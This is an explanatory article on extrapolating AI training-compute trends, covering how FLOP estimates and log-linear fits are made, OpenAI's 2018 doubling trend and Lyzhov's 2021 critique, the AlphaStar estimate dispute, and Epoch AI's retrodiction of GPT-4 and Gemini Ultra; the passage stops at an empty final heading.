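# Extending AI training-compute trends beyond the data: what a gap from a 3x-a-year line means

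## How a compute trend is fitted and how a gap from it is measured

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a machine-learning model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, so 1e25 FLOP is a 1 followed by 25 zeros operations. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip, not the size of a training run. Forecasters track training compute because models trained with more of it tend to perform better, and because it has grown at a fairly regular rate for long stretches. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected figures for 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. They found that compute doubled roughly every 20 months before 2010 and roughly every 6 months afterwards.

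A forecaster can extrapolate a regular growth rate by reading the fitted curve at dates after the last observation. Because the developers of many leading models do not publish their training compute, forecasters interested in the present often take the last model with a public figure, project its compute forward at, say, 3x a year, and report how far the real model's compute falls below the projection. This shortfall is the gap, and its size depends on the assumed growth rate, the line's starting point and the date at which the line is read.

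### Estimating training compute

Some developers state how much compute they used to train a model. When they don't, there are two main ways to estimate it. *Estimation*, part of the research institute Epoch AI's documentation for its public database of models, gives formulas for both.

One method counts operations. In the forward pass, where the model turns an input into an output, each connection costs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the connections, costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter for each piece of training data:

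$$C \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens} \times \text{epochs}$$

Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads, and epochs are complete passes through the data. Some models use only part of the network for each token, and for those the formula includes only the active part. Epoch AI's worked example is the original 2017 Transformer, in which a forward pass takes 3.1e8 FLOP per token. Multiplying that by 3, by 25,000 tokens per batch and by 300,000 batches gives a total of about 7e18 FLOP.

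The other method starts from the hardware:

$$C = \text{chips} \times \text{training time} \times \text{peak FLOP/s} \times \text{utilisation}$$

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that a training run achieves. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that it stays well below 100% because processors wait for data from memory and from other chips. Large runs typically achieve 30–50%. OpenAI's ImageGPT is known to have used about 2,500 days of work on a V100, an Nvidia chip with a peak of 1.25e14 FLOP/s. Epoch AI assumed a utilisation of 0.3 and estimated 8.1e21 FLOP. The same calculation with 0.5 gives 1.35e22 FLOP. Because the estimate depends on the assumed utilisation, Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has the details to do so.

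When neither method is possible, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, using the relationship between scores and compute in models whose compute is known. This is the weakest kind of evidence, since a developer can also raise scores with better data or methods.

Epoch AI grades its confidence in each entry. "Confident" means the 90% interval extends a factor of 3 either way, "likely" a factor of 10 and "speculative" a factor of 31. GPT-4's entry is speculative because the estimate is based on secondhand reports of the hardware and the length of the training run.

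Even these bands may be too narrow for some entries. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, named AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems from DeepMind, as the first models above 1e23 FLOP. A later table from Epoch AI puts them at 3.4e20 and 6.5e20 FLOP, more than 150 times lower. The definition of training may have changed, since most of the compute in the original estimates went into simulated games that generated data. Anyone who had started a trend line from either system would have had to lower it by a similar factor.

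Even in ordinary cases, the compute figure depends on which runs are counted. Sevilla and colleagues count only the final training run, not the trial runs that developers use to choose settings.

### Fitting the line

Something that multiplies by the same factor *g* every year traces a curve that soon runs off the page. Take logarithms and the curve becomes straight:

$$\log_{10} C = a + b\,t$$

Here *t* is the release date in years, *a* sets the height of the line and *b* is its slope. Ordinary least squares finds the *a* and *b* that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the models and the line. On this logarithmic scale, a vertical distance represents a ratio, so a model with half the compute given by the line is as far from the line as a model with twice that compute.

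The slope comes out in orders of magnitude a year. Two conversions turn it into the figures that people usually quote:

$$g = 10^{\,b} \qquad\qquad \text{doubling time in months} = \frac{12 \times \log_{10} 2}{b} \approx \frac{3.61}{b}$$

Growth of 3x a year is a slope of 0.48 orders of magnitude a year and a doubling time of 7.6 months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, gives a fit for the training compute of frontier language models since 2020 of 5x a year, or equivalently 0.7 orders of magnitude a year or a doubling every 5.2 months.

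A slope and a doubling time can describe the same growth rate, but rounding can make them disagree. For the largest models of 2015 to 2022, Sevilla and colleagues report a slope of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, which converts to 2.5x a year, and a doubling time of 9.9 months, which converts to 2.3x a year. Over five years, the slope implies growth of 100x and the doubling time 67x (calculated from the reported figures).

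### Two kinds of interval

The confidence interval on a fitted slope measures uncertainty about the average growth rate, not how far a single model might fall from the trend line. Epoch AI ran a log-linear regression on 428 notable models released since 2010 and found that training compute grew 4.7x a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 4.3x to 5.2x. (The headline of the same analysis gives 4.4x.) The interval is narrow because 428 models are enough to estimate an average rate fairly precisely, even though individual models vary widely. In the same data, Nvidia's Eagle 2 of January 2025 has 4.7e22 FLOP and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 of the following month has 2.1e26, about 4,500 times as much.

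The range for a single new model is a prediction interval. Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response*, from the university's statistics course, gives the formula. In the notation of the fitted line above, it reads:

$$a + b\,t \;\pm\; k\,s\,\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(t-\bar{t})^{2}}{S}}$$

Here *a* + *bt* is the height of the line on the logarithmic scale at the future date *t*. The number of models is *n*, t̄ is their average release date, and *S* is the sum of the squared differences between their release dates and that average. The residual standard error *s* is a measure of how widely the models scatter around the line, and *k* is a multiplier that depends on how sure the forecaster wants to be. The 1 under the root accounts for the new model's own scatter. Without this term, the formula gives the confidence interval for the line itself.

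The other two terms account for error in the fitted line. The term 1/*n* reflects uncertainty about the line's height and shrinks as data are added. The last term reflects uncertainty about its slope. The line pivots around the average date of the data, so the interval widens with distance from that date as any error in the slope has a larger effect.

A rough calculation shows how different the two intervals can be. Epoch AI reports an R² of 0.60 for its 428 models, which means that the release date accounts for 60% of the variation in the logarithm of compute. Suppose that the release dates have a standard deviation of about 3.5 years. The scatter around the line is then

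$$0.67 \times 3.5 \times \sqrt{0.40/0.60} \approx 1.9$$

orders of magnitude, where 0.67 is the slope for 4.7x a year. A 90% prediction interval for the next notable model would run about three orders of magnitude in each direction (arithmetic, on the assumed spread of dates). So the growth rate is known to within about 10%, and the next model to within a factor of a thousand or so. A fit to only the largest models has far less scatter, though it also has fewer models behind it.

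Neither interval allows for a change in the process. The formula uses only quantities from past models and assumes that the new model follows the same line with the same scatter. It has no term for a chip shortage, a laboratory that moves its spending elsewhere or a bend in the trend. It also treats the errors as independent, which is doubtful when a few companies train many of the models on the same clusters. Because the horizontal axis is time, every forecast lies outside the range of the data. The course text *Prediction and Robustness* advises against such extrapolation and warns that data give no evidence of a linear relation outside their range.

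### Which models the line describes

The fitted growth rate depends on which models are included. Epoch AI's fits through May 2024, for example, ranged from 4.1x a year for all notable models to 9.5x a year for notable language models.

Epoch AI calls a model notable if it has a highly cited paper, a state-of-the-art result, historical importance or significant use. This group includes many small academic systems, so a line fitted to it passes through the middle of the field. The largest models are normally far above that line and can remain above it long after their own growth has slowed. In data from Sevilla and colleagues, the training compute of large-scale models began about two orders of magnitude above that of regular models and doubled every 9.9 months, against 5.7 months for regular models. At those rates, the regular trend would have needed more than seven years to catch up, and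 a forecaster who compared the largest models with it would have seen no shortfall during that time.

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines frontier models as those that were among the ten largest by training compute when released. This group is usually better for studying the biggest systems. The number ten is a convention, but Epoch AI found that the slope hardly changed with cutoffs from five to twenty models.

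Sevilla and colleagues caution against fitting a trend only to record-setting systems, because a few compute-heavy outliers dominate such a series. In their own record-setting series after 2015, compute grows about 2x a year with AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero included, and roughly 3x a year without them, which is about the pace of 2010–2015. The compute estimates for those two systems later fell by a factor of more than 150.

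A line could also follow the models with the highest benchmark scores. The best model is not necessarily the one trained with the most compute, so a low compute figure for the current leader may mean only that its developer needed less compute to get the same result. That model would fall below a line through the models trained with the most compute, even if another laboratory had trained a model that was on the line.

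### Observed and counterfactual scale

A model's observed scale is the compute used in its actual training run, and the evidence for that figure can be strong or weak. A system is disclosed if its developer has published the compute or the inputs needed to calculate it. It is estimated if outsiders have filled in some of the inputs themselves, with the error bands described above.

The counterfactual scale is the compute a model would have had if the trend had continued. A trend line fitted to data on earlier models gives this figure for any date, including dates when nobody released a model.

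The observed value is the training compute of the largest known system, meaning the one with the highest public estimate, which may not be the largest that exists. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5e26 FLOP. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues counted 81 models above 1e23 FLOP and another 86, including Anthropic's Claude 3, that might exceed that level but lacked confirmed details. They added that laboratories may train large models without ever announcing them. The compute of the largest known system is therefore a lower bound on that of the largest existing system, if the estimate is accurate.

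### Calculating the gap

The gap *G* is the counterfactual scale at a given date divided by the observed scale of the system under comparison. If the line starts from that system itself, with compute C₀, the line stands at C₀ × *g*ᵗ after *t* years, and C₀ cancels:

$$G = \frac{C_0 \times g^{\,t}}{C_0} = g^{\,t}$$

If the line starts elsewhere, from an older model or from a fitted value, nothing cancels, and the gap is the line's value L(t) divided by the system's compute:

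$$G = \frac{L(t)}{C_0}$$

The base-10 logarithm of the gap *G* gives its size in orders of magnitude, and the base-2 logarithm gives its size in doublings. Dividing log *G* by log *g* gives the number of years the system is behind the line.

Suppose a hypothetical system was trained with 1e25 FLOP, and the trend line was at the same value on the day of its release. If the line grows 3x a year, it reaches 9e25 FLOP two years later, and the gap is 9x. The table also shows the gap for a faster growth rate, and for a line that was already at twice the system's compute on the day of release.

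| Line | Compute on the line after two years | Gap | Orders of magnitude | Doublings | Years behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x a year, from the system | 9e25 | 9x | 0.95 | 3.2 | 2 |
| 5x a year, from the system | 2.5e26 | 25x | 1.40 | 4.6 | 2 |
| 3x a year, from twice the system's compute | 1.8e26 | 18x | 1.26 | 4.2 | 2.6 |

In the first two rows, the system is two years behind because two years have passed. Changing the growth rate changes the ratio but not the number of years. The system's own compute doesn't affect the result either. At 3x a year, the gap is 9x whether the system used 1e24, 1e25 or 1e26. Because the calculation gives the same answer for any model, it provides no information about the model.

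The third row does depend on the system, so any error in the system's estimate carries over to it. If the 1e25 estimate could be off by a factor of 3 in either direction, the gap could be anywhere from 6x to 54x, without counting uncertainty in the trend line.

The gap also depends on when it is measured, because the line rises every day but the record rises only when someone releases a bigger model. Google released Gemini 1.0 Ultra on 6 December 2023, and Epoch AI estimates its compute at 5e25 FLOP. None of the 2024 models in Epoch AI's table exceeds it, so by the end of 2024 a line starting at Gemini Ultra and growing 4x a year had reached 4.4 times the record. Seven weeks later, on 17 February 2025, xAI released Grok 3, with an estimated 3.5e26 FLOP. The line works out to about 2.6e26 FLOP on that date, so the largest known model was above it.

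## OpenAI's 2018 trend and the hundredfold gap of 2021

In May 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Extending that trend to the spring of 2021 gave about 100 times the compute of the largest run that anyone could find. This estimate of the gap relied on a search for actual models as well as a growth rate and a date.

### What OpenAI fitted

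OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) covers fifteen systems, from AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that popularized deep learning, to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two game-playing programs that DeepMind published in late 2017. Each system had to be relatively well known, use a lot of compute for its time and come with enough information to estimate that compute, so the chart leaves out any large run that nobody described.

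The chart measures compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.6e19 FLOP. AlexNet took about 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, and AlphaGo Zero took more than 300,000 times as much, or at least 1,700. OpenAI aimed to get each estimate right to within a factor of 2 or 3 and checked most of them with the systems' authors. Some estimates required bolder guesses. For example, Google had trained the production version of its translation system on 100 to 1,000 times more data, but in one pass instead of ten, so OpenAI multiplied its estimate by the square root of 1,000, about 32.

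The doubling time in OpenAI's post changed slightly after publication. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), which appeared the day after the post, gives it as 3.5 months, while the current version of the post gives 3.4. Over three years, that correction raises the implied growth from about 1,250x to 1,540x. OpenAI's rounded figure, "a factor of 10 each year", gives 1,000x.

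OpenAI wrote that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend wouldn't continue in the short term, and that past trends can't show how long it will last. It didn't forecast that growth would continue at this rate. New AI chips and better ways of training on many chips in parallel favoured further growth. Spending also seemed to have plenty of room to rise, since the largest runs used hardware worth a few million dollars and the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. But OpenAI expected cost and physics to limit growth eventually. In an addendum of November 2019, it extended the data back to 1959 and repeated that it was difficult to be confident the rapid growth would stop. The addendum included no system later than AlphaZero, which was by then almost two years old.

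### Lyzhov's test

In *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Alex Lyzhov (2021) added estimates for large experiments published since 2018 to OpenAI's chart. The compute of the largest run had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021.

The largest of the newer models was GPT-3, OpenAI's May 2020 language model, which took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train. Sevilla and colleagues report Lyzhov's ratio of GPT-3's training compute to AlphaGo Zero's as 1.5. Using the 1,700 petaflop/s-days derived above for AlphaGo Zero, the ratio is 2.1, or just over one doubling. By either figure, the record grew little in the 31 months between the two models, while OpenAI's trend implied growth of nearly 600x.

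Lyzhov wrote that staying on the line would have required an experiment about 100 times larger than GPT-3. GPT-3 may have cost $5–12 million, and chips hadn't improved much since, so the larger experiment would have cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion.

### Why the same doubling time gives two gaps

Suppose the line starts from AlphaGo Zero instead. Three years of doubling every 3.4 months then give

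$$2^{36/3.4} \approx 1{,}540$$

This is fifteen times Lyzhov's gap, at the same growth rate. The choice of model explains little of the difference. GPT-3 used 1.5 times as much training compute as AlphaGo Zero, so measuring against GPT-3 reduces the gap to about 1,000x. Counting from AlphaGo Zero's release in October 2017, about 42 months before Lyzhov's post, raises the gap to GPT-3 to 3,500x.

The rest comes from the starting point. Lyzhov read the 100x gap from the fitted line. If a line starting at AlphaGo Zero gives a gap of 3,500x instead, AlphaGo Zero must have been about 35 times above the fitted line.

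*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, puts the trend line at 20,000 petaflop/s-days on the day of GPT-3's release. Extended back to October 2017, the line is at only about 34 petaflop/s-days, so AlphaGo Zero was some 50 times above it.

| Line | Compared with | Read at | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AlphaGo Zero | AlphaGo Zero | Three years on | 1,540x |
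| From AlphaGo Zero | GPT-3 | Spring 2021 | 3,500x |
| Fitted, Lyzhov | GPT-3 | Spring 2021 | 100x |
| Fitted, Lohn and Musser | GPT-3 | May 2020 | 5.5x |
| Fitted, Lohn and Musser | GPT-3 | Spring 2021 | about 45x |
| Fitted, Lohn and Musser | GPT-3 | End of 2021 | about 275x |

All the gaps except Lyzhov's are calculated from the published figures. The two fitted lines differ by about a factor of 2 in spring 2021, or four months of growth at this rate.

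The last three rows also show how quickly a gap builds up when the line is this steep. GPT-3 was 5.5x below the line when it came out, a modest shortfall for a series that spans more than six orders of magnitude. Most of the hundredfold gap arose in the following year, because nobody published a model trained with much more compute.

### The AlphaStar dispute

One reply to Lyzhov's post raised AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, as a possible exception. An earlier calculation on the forum had put its training compute at 2.4e24 FLOP, which made the trend look roughly on track. Lyzhov's own estimate was 2.0e23, about the same as AlphaGo Zero's. Another reply lowered the estimate to 6e22, arguing that Lyzhov had confused TPU chips, Google's AI processors, with the boards that hold several of them.

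The first two estimates had quite different inputs, as the exchange under Lyzhov's post sets out:

| Input | Earlier calculation | Lyzhov |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 600 | 12 |
| Days of training | 14 | 44 |
| TPUs per agent | 16 | 32 |
| Utilisation | 50% | 33% |
| Total | 2.4e24 FLOP | 2.0e23 FLOP |

The number of agents matters most. DeepMind trained AlphaStar as a league of agents that played against each other. According to its first blog post, the league ran for 14 days with 16 TPUs for each agent. The earlier calculation was based on all 600 agents having their TPUs for the full 14 days, but Lyzhov thought that they had trained one after another, so that each had the hardware for only a six-hundredth of the time. However, Lyzhov based the 2.0e23 estimate on a later *Nature* paper about an upgraded version, in which 12 agents each used 32 TPUs for 44 days, so the two figures refer to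 different training runs.

Readers of the same forum came up with estimates of AlphaStar's training compute from 6e22 to 2.4e24, even though DeepMind had described this system in more detail than most. That is a factor of 40, enough to change the conclusion. At the high end, AlphaStar would have used almost eight times as much compute as GPT-3. Lyzhov's gap would have shrunk from 100x to about 13x, and the record would have been 13 months behind the line instead of 23. At the low end, AlphaStar used less compute than AlphaGo Zero and did not affect the record. The lower estimates are better supported, since the *Nature* paper states the number of agents, chips and days, while the high one depends on an ambiguous sentence in a blog post.

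### The Go programs at the end of the series

AlphaGo Zero also made the line steeper. In a least-squares fit, a model's effect on the slope is proportional to its distance from the average date, so a huge system in the last few months of the period steepens the line, while one in the middle mostly raises it. AlphaGo Master, from earlier in 2017, has the same effect in later datasets, but OpenAI's chart doesn't include it.

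Sevilla and colleagues refitted the trend from AlexNet to AlphaZero with 31 models instead of 15 and found a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's. Without the seven largest-scale systems, it was 4.5 months. Over three years, doubling every 3.7 months multiplies compute by about 850, while doubling every 4.5 months multiplies it by 256, so including those seven systems more than triples the implied growth. Training compute for the large-scale systems alone doubled every 3.0 months until December 2017 and every 8.7 months afterwards.

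One explanation is that a single trend slowed down. Sevilla and colleagues prefer another, that companies began to spend far more on a few flagship projects in late 2015. The largest systems then jumped well above the rest of the field and grew more slowly from there. OpenAI fitted one line to both groups, which made the jump look like part of the growth rate. If that's right, the line was too steep from the start, and this accounts for some of Lyzhov's gap. Epoch AI later reached a similar view of the two AlphaGo systems, which make growth in its data look faster before their release and slower after it.

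AlphaGo Zero seems to have been an unusually expensive project. Sevilla and colleagues cite rough estimates of $35 million for its training and $4.6 million for GPT-3's, even though GPT-3 used more compute. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* estimates that AlphaZero reached the same level of play with an eighth of the compute. A forecaster who starts the line at AlphaGo Zero assumes that other developers would keep outspending a project whose results DeepMind itself soon matched with much less compute.

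The slowdown is less severe if the Go programs are left out. The largest remaining estimates that OpenAI lists are from 2016. They are 79 petaflop/s-days for Google's translation system, with the guessed factor of 32, and 22 to 31 for Neural Architecture Search, a project that trained 12,800 networks to find a good design. Between either of these and GPT-3, compute doubled roughly every six to eight months (arithmetic). This growth was much slower than OpenAI's trend, but far from the standstill that appears when AlphaGo Zero is the starting point. Sevilla and colleagues found a similar doubling time of 7.5 months for the record-setting models of 2016 to 2022, excluding AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero.

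### The cost of staying on the line

Lohn and Musser argued that the trend would have to end soon even if it hadn't already. They estimated what it would cost to train models that kept up with the trend. At Google's advertised rates for renting TPUs, and with the chips always running at full speed, a petaflop/s-day cost about $450, which put GPT-3 at $1.65 million. They considered $4.6 million more realistic but used low prices on purpose, to avoid exaggerating how fast costs would rise. The trend implied a model of just over a million petaflop/s-days by the end of 2021, at a cost of more than $450 million.

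After that the numbers soon become absurd. Lohn and Musser compared the price of the largest model on the line with some famous public projects:

| Date | A training run on the line would cost as much as |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The National Ignition Facility, $3.5 billion |
| May 2023 | The search for the Higgs boson, $13.25 billion |
| October 2024 | A year of the Apollo program at the same share of GDP, about $450 billion |
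| June 2026 | The entire US GDP |

Cheaper chips would have delayed this only slightly. If the compute a dollar buys doubled every four years, the line would reach US GDP five months later, in November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, in May 2027. Lohn and Musser did a similar calculation for the supply of chips and found that, by December 2025, one training run would need every accelerator in every cloud data centre for three years. Having ten times as many accelerators would delay this by only a year.

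Less than two months after OpenAI's post, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called the growth rate astoundingly fast. According to *On AI and Compute*, Carey also pointed out that the compute available per dollar was growing about 4 to 12 times more slowly than the compute used in these projects. Most of the growth therefore came from companies spending more, and budgets can't grow tenfold every year for long.

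The cost argument is convincing because its conclusion survives large errors in the inputs. At a doubling time of 3.4 months, even a tenfold error in price moves a date by less than a year. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend should break within two to three years at the latest, which leaves open whether it had broken in 2018, in 2020 or not yet. They write that the 3.4-month doubling continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3, but later count GPT-3's position below the line as a sign that the slowdown may have begun. GPT-3's 5.5x shortfall is consistent with both descriptions.

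### How complete the search was

Lyzhov looked at actual models to see whether growth had already slowed, and wrote that to the best of their knowledge no experiment had used more compute than those on the chart. The evidence of a slowdown comes from that search, which found less than one doubling in three years. The 100x gap is the same finding expressed as a distance from the trend line, and there would have been no gap if Lyzhov had found a run as large as the line implied.

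The search could only cover published experiments, but leading laboratories usually described their largest models in papers until 2023, when they began to withhold training-compute figures. For example, GPT-3's compute was public, as were the chips and number of days used to train AlphaStar.

But the data on training compute were incomplete. In 2018, OpenAI had suggested that companies might be doing training runs on the scale of AlphaGo Zero for their products. Sevilla and colleagues list undisclosed large models among the possible causes of the slowdown in their data, along with the chip shortage of 2020–22, the difficulty of building large clusters and limits on budgets. They also note that some papers omit the training time. For example, according to Lohn and Musser, Nvidia and Microsoft described the hardware they used to train Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model that came out six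 months after Lyzhov's post, but not how long they used it. InfoQ (2022) quotes Lennart Heim, one of Sevilla's co-authors, as saying that the available data on training compute was a bottleneck for their research.

The assumption was reasonable but not safe. Even if it was wrong, a hidden run would have had to be enormous to keep the record on the trend line. If a company had secretly trained a model with ten times the compute of GPT-3, the record would have grown 15x in the 42 months after AlphaGo Zero. That is a doubling about every 11 months, still a severe slowdown from every 3.4 months. Only a run about 100 times the size of GPT-3 would have reached the line. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on what was effectively one of the five largest supercomputers in the world, so a company would have needed that machine for 100 times as long, or a far bigger one that nobody had heard of.

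## Predicting GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra from GPT-3

When Lyzhov wrote in spring 2021, the largest known model had used about a hundredth of the training compute that OpenAI's trend line predicted. Developers trained much larger models over the next three years, and by May 2024 Epoch AI had compute estimates for the two largest, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Epoch AI drew a new line from GPT-3, growing 4x or 5x a year instead of OpenAI's 10x, and checked whether it matched those estimates. This is a retrodiction, a "prediction" of values the forecaster already knows.

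### The calculation

GPT-3 came out at the end of May 2020, with about 3e23 FLOP of training compute. GPT-4 followed in mid-March 2023, just under 2.8 years later. At 4x a year, the line had by then reached

$$3\times10^{23} \times 4^{2.797} \approx 1.4\times10^{25}$$

which Epoch AI rounds to 1e25. The table gives its other results, with a 3x line added for comparison (arithmetic):

| Line from GPT-3 | GPT-4, March 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, December 2023 |
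|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 6.5e24 | 1.4e25 |
| 4x a year | 1e25 | 4e25 |
| 5x a year | 3e25 | 8e25 |
| Epoch AI's estimate of the model | 2e25 | 5e25 |

The estimated training compute of both models falls between the 4x and 5x lines and is more than three times the value on the 3x line. By these estimates, compute grew 4.5x a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 4.2x a year from GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra.

Epoch AI chose GPT-3 because it was the largest model at the start of the decade. It was also a big jump from Google's chatbot Meena, which had come out only four months earlier and used about a third as much compute (1.1e23 FLOP in Epoch AI's later table). A line starting at Meena has to grow 5.4x a year to reach GPT-4's compute. At 4x a year, it ends up 2.5 times too low.

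### Where the three estimates come from

GPT-3's figure is the most secure of the three. It is the 3,640 petaflop/s-days from the previous section, which convert to 3.1e23 FLOP.

OpenAI published nothing comparable for GPT-4. In a list of models above 1e25 FLOP, Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1e25 FLOP and grades the estimate "low-precision". The database's more cautious grade, "speculative", allows an error of a factor of 31 either way, so growth since GPT-3 could have been from 1.3x to 15x a year. Even Epoch AI's narrowest band, a factor of 3, would allow 3.0x to 6.7x a year (our calculation).

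The list's figure for Gemini Ultra combines an estimate based on hardware with one based on benchmark scores. Each benchmark has an S-shaped curve of score against compute, from which a compute value is read, and the benchmark estimate is the median of these values. Epoch AI tested this method on held-out models whose compute was known. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the 90% interval for the error ran from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate was 4.6 times too high for DeepSeek-V2 and about a third too low for Llama 3 405B. An error of up to a factor of 2.2 in either direction in Gemini Ultra's estimate would put growth since GPT-3 between 3.4x and 5.3x a year.

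The 3x line would be right only if both estimates were more than three times too high. Either error is plausible by itself, but both together are less likely because the estimates rest on partly different evidence. Still, nobody outside the two companies can rule out that both are wrong by that much.

Still, the exercise has a great advantage over a gap of *g*ᵗ measured from the last disclosed model, because it tests the trend line. Epoch AI's estimates of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra don't depend on the line, so it could have missed them by any factor.

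### Was it a prediction?

Epoch AI fitted its 4–5x rate to data through May 2024, which include GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Two models among 333 hardly affect the rate for notable models. They affect the fits to the ten largest models more, because those fits use fewer data points and both models are near the end of the period. Apart from any effect on the slope, Epoch AI already knew how large the two models were when it chose "4–5x" to summarize several different fits.

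The study also describes what would have happened with only the data from before GPT-3. Notable models had grown 3.2x a year since 2010, with a 90% interval of 2.7x to 3.8x. Frontier models, the ten largest at any time, had grown 6.9x, with an interval of 5.9x to 8.0x. Epoch AI comments that this would have led to a much less certain projection, but one still reasonably consistent with both models. The ranges are these (arithmetic):

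| Rate from data before GPT-3 | GPT-4, March 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2x a year, notable models | 8e24 | 1.8e25 |
| 6.9x a year, frontier models | 7e25 | 2.7e26 |
| Epoch AI's estimate of the model | 2.1e25 | 5.0e25 |

This was a fairly easy test because the range spans almost a factor of 9 for GPT-4 and a factor of 15 for Gemini Ultra. If no one had trained anything larger than GPT-4 by December 2023, the record would still have been inside the Gemini Ultra range. Neither rate was accurate by itself, and the models fell inside the ranges because one rate was too slow and the other too fast. The notable rate gave an estimate 2.7 times too low for GPT-4. The frontier rate, which Epoch AI considers the better guide to the largest models, gave estimates more than three times too high for GPT-4 and more than five times too high for Gemini Ultra.

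The test excludes much faster and much slower growth. OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time, extended from GPT-3, would have given 2.8e26 FLOP by the release of GPT-4, 13 times the estimate for GPT-4. The 20-month doubling time from before deep learning would have given only about 1e24 FLOP.

The most relevant published rate available to forecasters at the time was 2.3x a year, which Sevilla and colleagues reported for large-scale models in February 2022. Extending that rate from GPT-3 gives 3.1e24 FLOP for GPT-4 and 5.7e24 for Gemini Ultra, which are about seven and nine times too low. Sevilla and colleagues had warned that the apparent slowdown among large models might be noise, since they had so few of them.

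Epoch AI reports this older rate in a footnote. By 2024 it had changed its definition of the largest models from those well above the average of their time to those in the running top ten. On the 2024 data, the old definition gives growth of 3.7x a year since 2010, and the new one gives 5.3x. Epoch AI had sensible reasons for the change, since the top-ten rule is simpler and less sensitive to outliers, but it chose the rule knowing what rate each definition gave.

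### The choice of models and of curve

The 5.3x figure comes from fitting a straight line to all the frontier models from 2010 to May 2024. Growth was slower in the second half of that period. Epoch AI estimates the rate since 2018 at 4.2x a year, or 3.3x if the fit includes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which raise the middle of the series and so flatten the trend after it. Extending the three rates from GPT-3 to December 2023 gives 1.1e26, 4.7e25 and 2.0e25 FLOP, respectively. Gemini Ultra's 5e25 is close to the middle estimate and differs from the other two by at least a factor of 2.

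Growth rates vary even more among narrower groups of models. Training compute grew 5.3x a year for OpenAI's top models, 4.9x for Google DeepMind's and 7.1x for Meta's. For OpenAI's flagship GPT models alone, it grew 10.9x a year, but that estimate is based on only five models, and its 90% interval runs from 4.0x to 62.6x.

Epoch AI compared four curves to decide whether a straight line was the right shape. On a logarithmic scale, the simple exponential is one straight line, and the kinked exponential is two lines with different slopes that meet at a break. In the discontinuous version, the second line can also start higher or lower than the first one ends, so compute can jump up or down at the break. The hyperbolic curve bends upwards throughout because its growth rate keeps rising.

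A more flexible curve always fits past data at least as well as a simpler version of the same curve, so the comparison has to penalize the extra flexibility. Epoch AI used the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

$$\text{BIC} = k\ln n - 2\ln \hat{L}$$

Here *k* is the number of fitted parameters, *n* is the number of models in the data and L̂ is the likelihood of the data under the best version of the curve. A lower score is better. With 333 models, each extra parameter adds 5.8 points to the score, so it helps only if the closer fit lowers the score by more than that. As a second check, Epoch AI used cross-validation, which fits the curve to nine tenths of the models and measures its error on the remaining tenth. It also repeated the whole comparison on 1,000 random resamples of the data.

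For the frontier models, the results were:

| Curve | BIC with AlphaGo Master and Zero | Recent growth | BIC without them | Recent growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple exponential | 239 | 5.3x | 222 | 5.3x |
| Kinked | 201 | 3.3x | 202 | 4.2x |
| Discontinuous | 195 | 4.4x | 203 | 4.8x |
| Hyperbolic | 276 | – | 262 | – |

A curve with a break fits better than a single line in every resample, so growth among the largest models slowed, probably between late 2016 and mid-2019. Whether compute also jumped at the break is unclear. The discontinuous curve scores 6 points better when the AlphaGo systems are included, but the kinked curve scores 2 points better when they are left out. This matters for forecasting because the four fits with a break give recent growth rates from 3.3x to 4.8x a year. Epoch AI summarizes recent frontier growth as 4x a year but says it isn't confident in this interpretation.

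Its explanation for the break is also tentative. Until about 2018, experiments were small compared with the hardware available, so developers could scale up quickly once they saw that scaling worked. Beyond roughly 1e22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to arrive.

For notable models as a whole, no curve clearly fit best. The simple exponential had the best BIC, but the others were within 10 points, and the cross-validation errors were nearly identical (3.24 to 3.28). The kinked curve beat the simple one in 42% of the resamples. When Epoch AI let the data choose the date of a kink, the 90% interval for that date ran from November 2013 to October 2023, and the 90% interval for growth after the kink ran from 3.9x to 107,494x a year. The upper bound on growth comes from resamples with a kink so late that the final segment was almost vertical. Epoch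 AI concluded that it couldn't rule out an acceleration.

BIC and ordinary cross-validation don't measure how well a curve forecasts. BIC compares fits to past data, and ordinary cross-validation leaves out models scattered over the whole period, so the curve only has to fill in points between others used to fit it. A forecaster needs to know how far a curve fitted to data up to 2020 misses in 2023. The study's only calculation that comes close to testing this is the one with pre-GPT-3 rates.

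### Whether the trend "has held"

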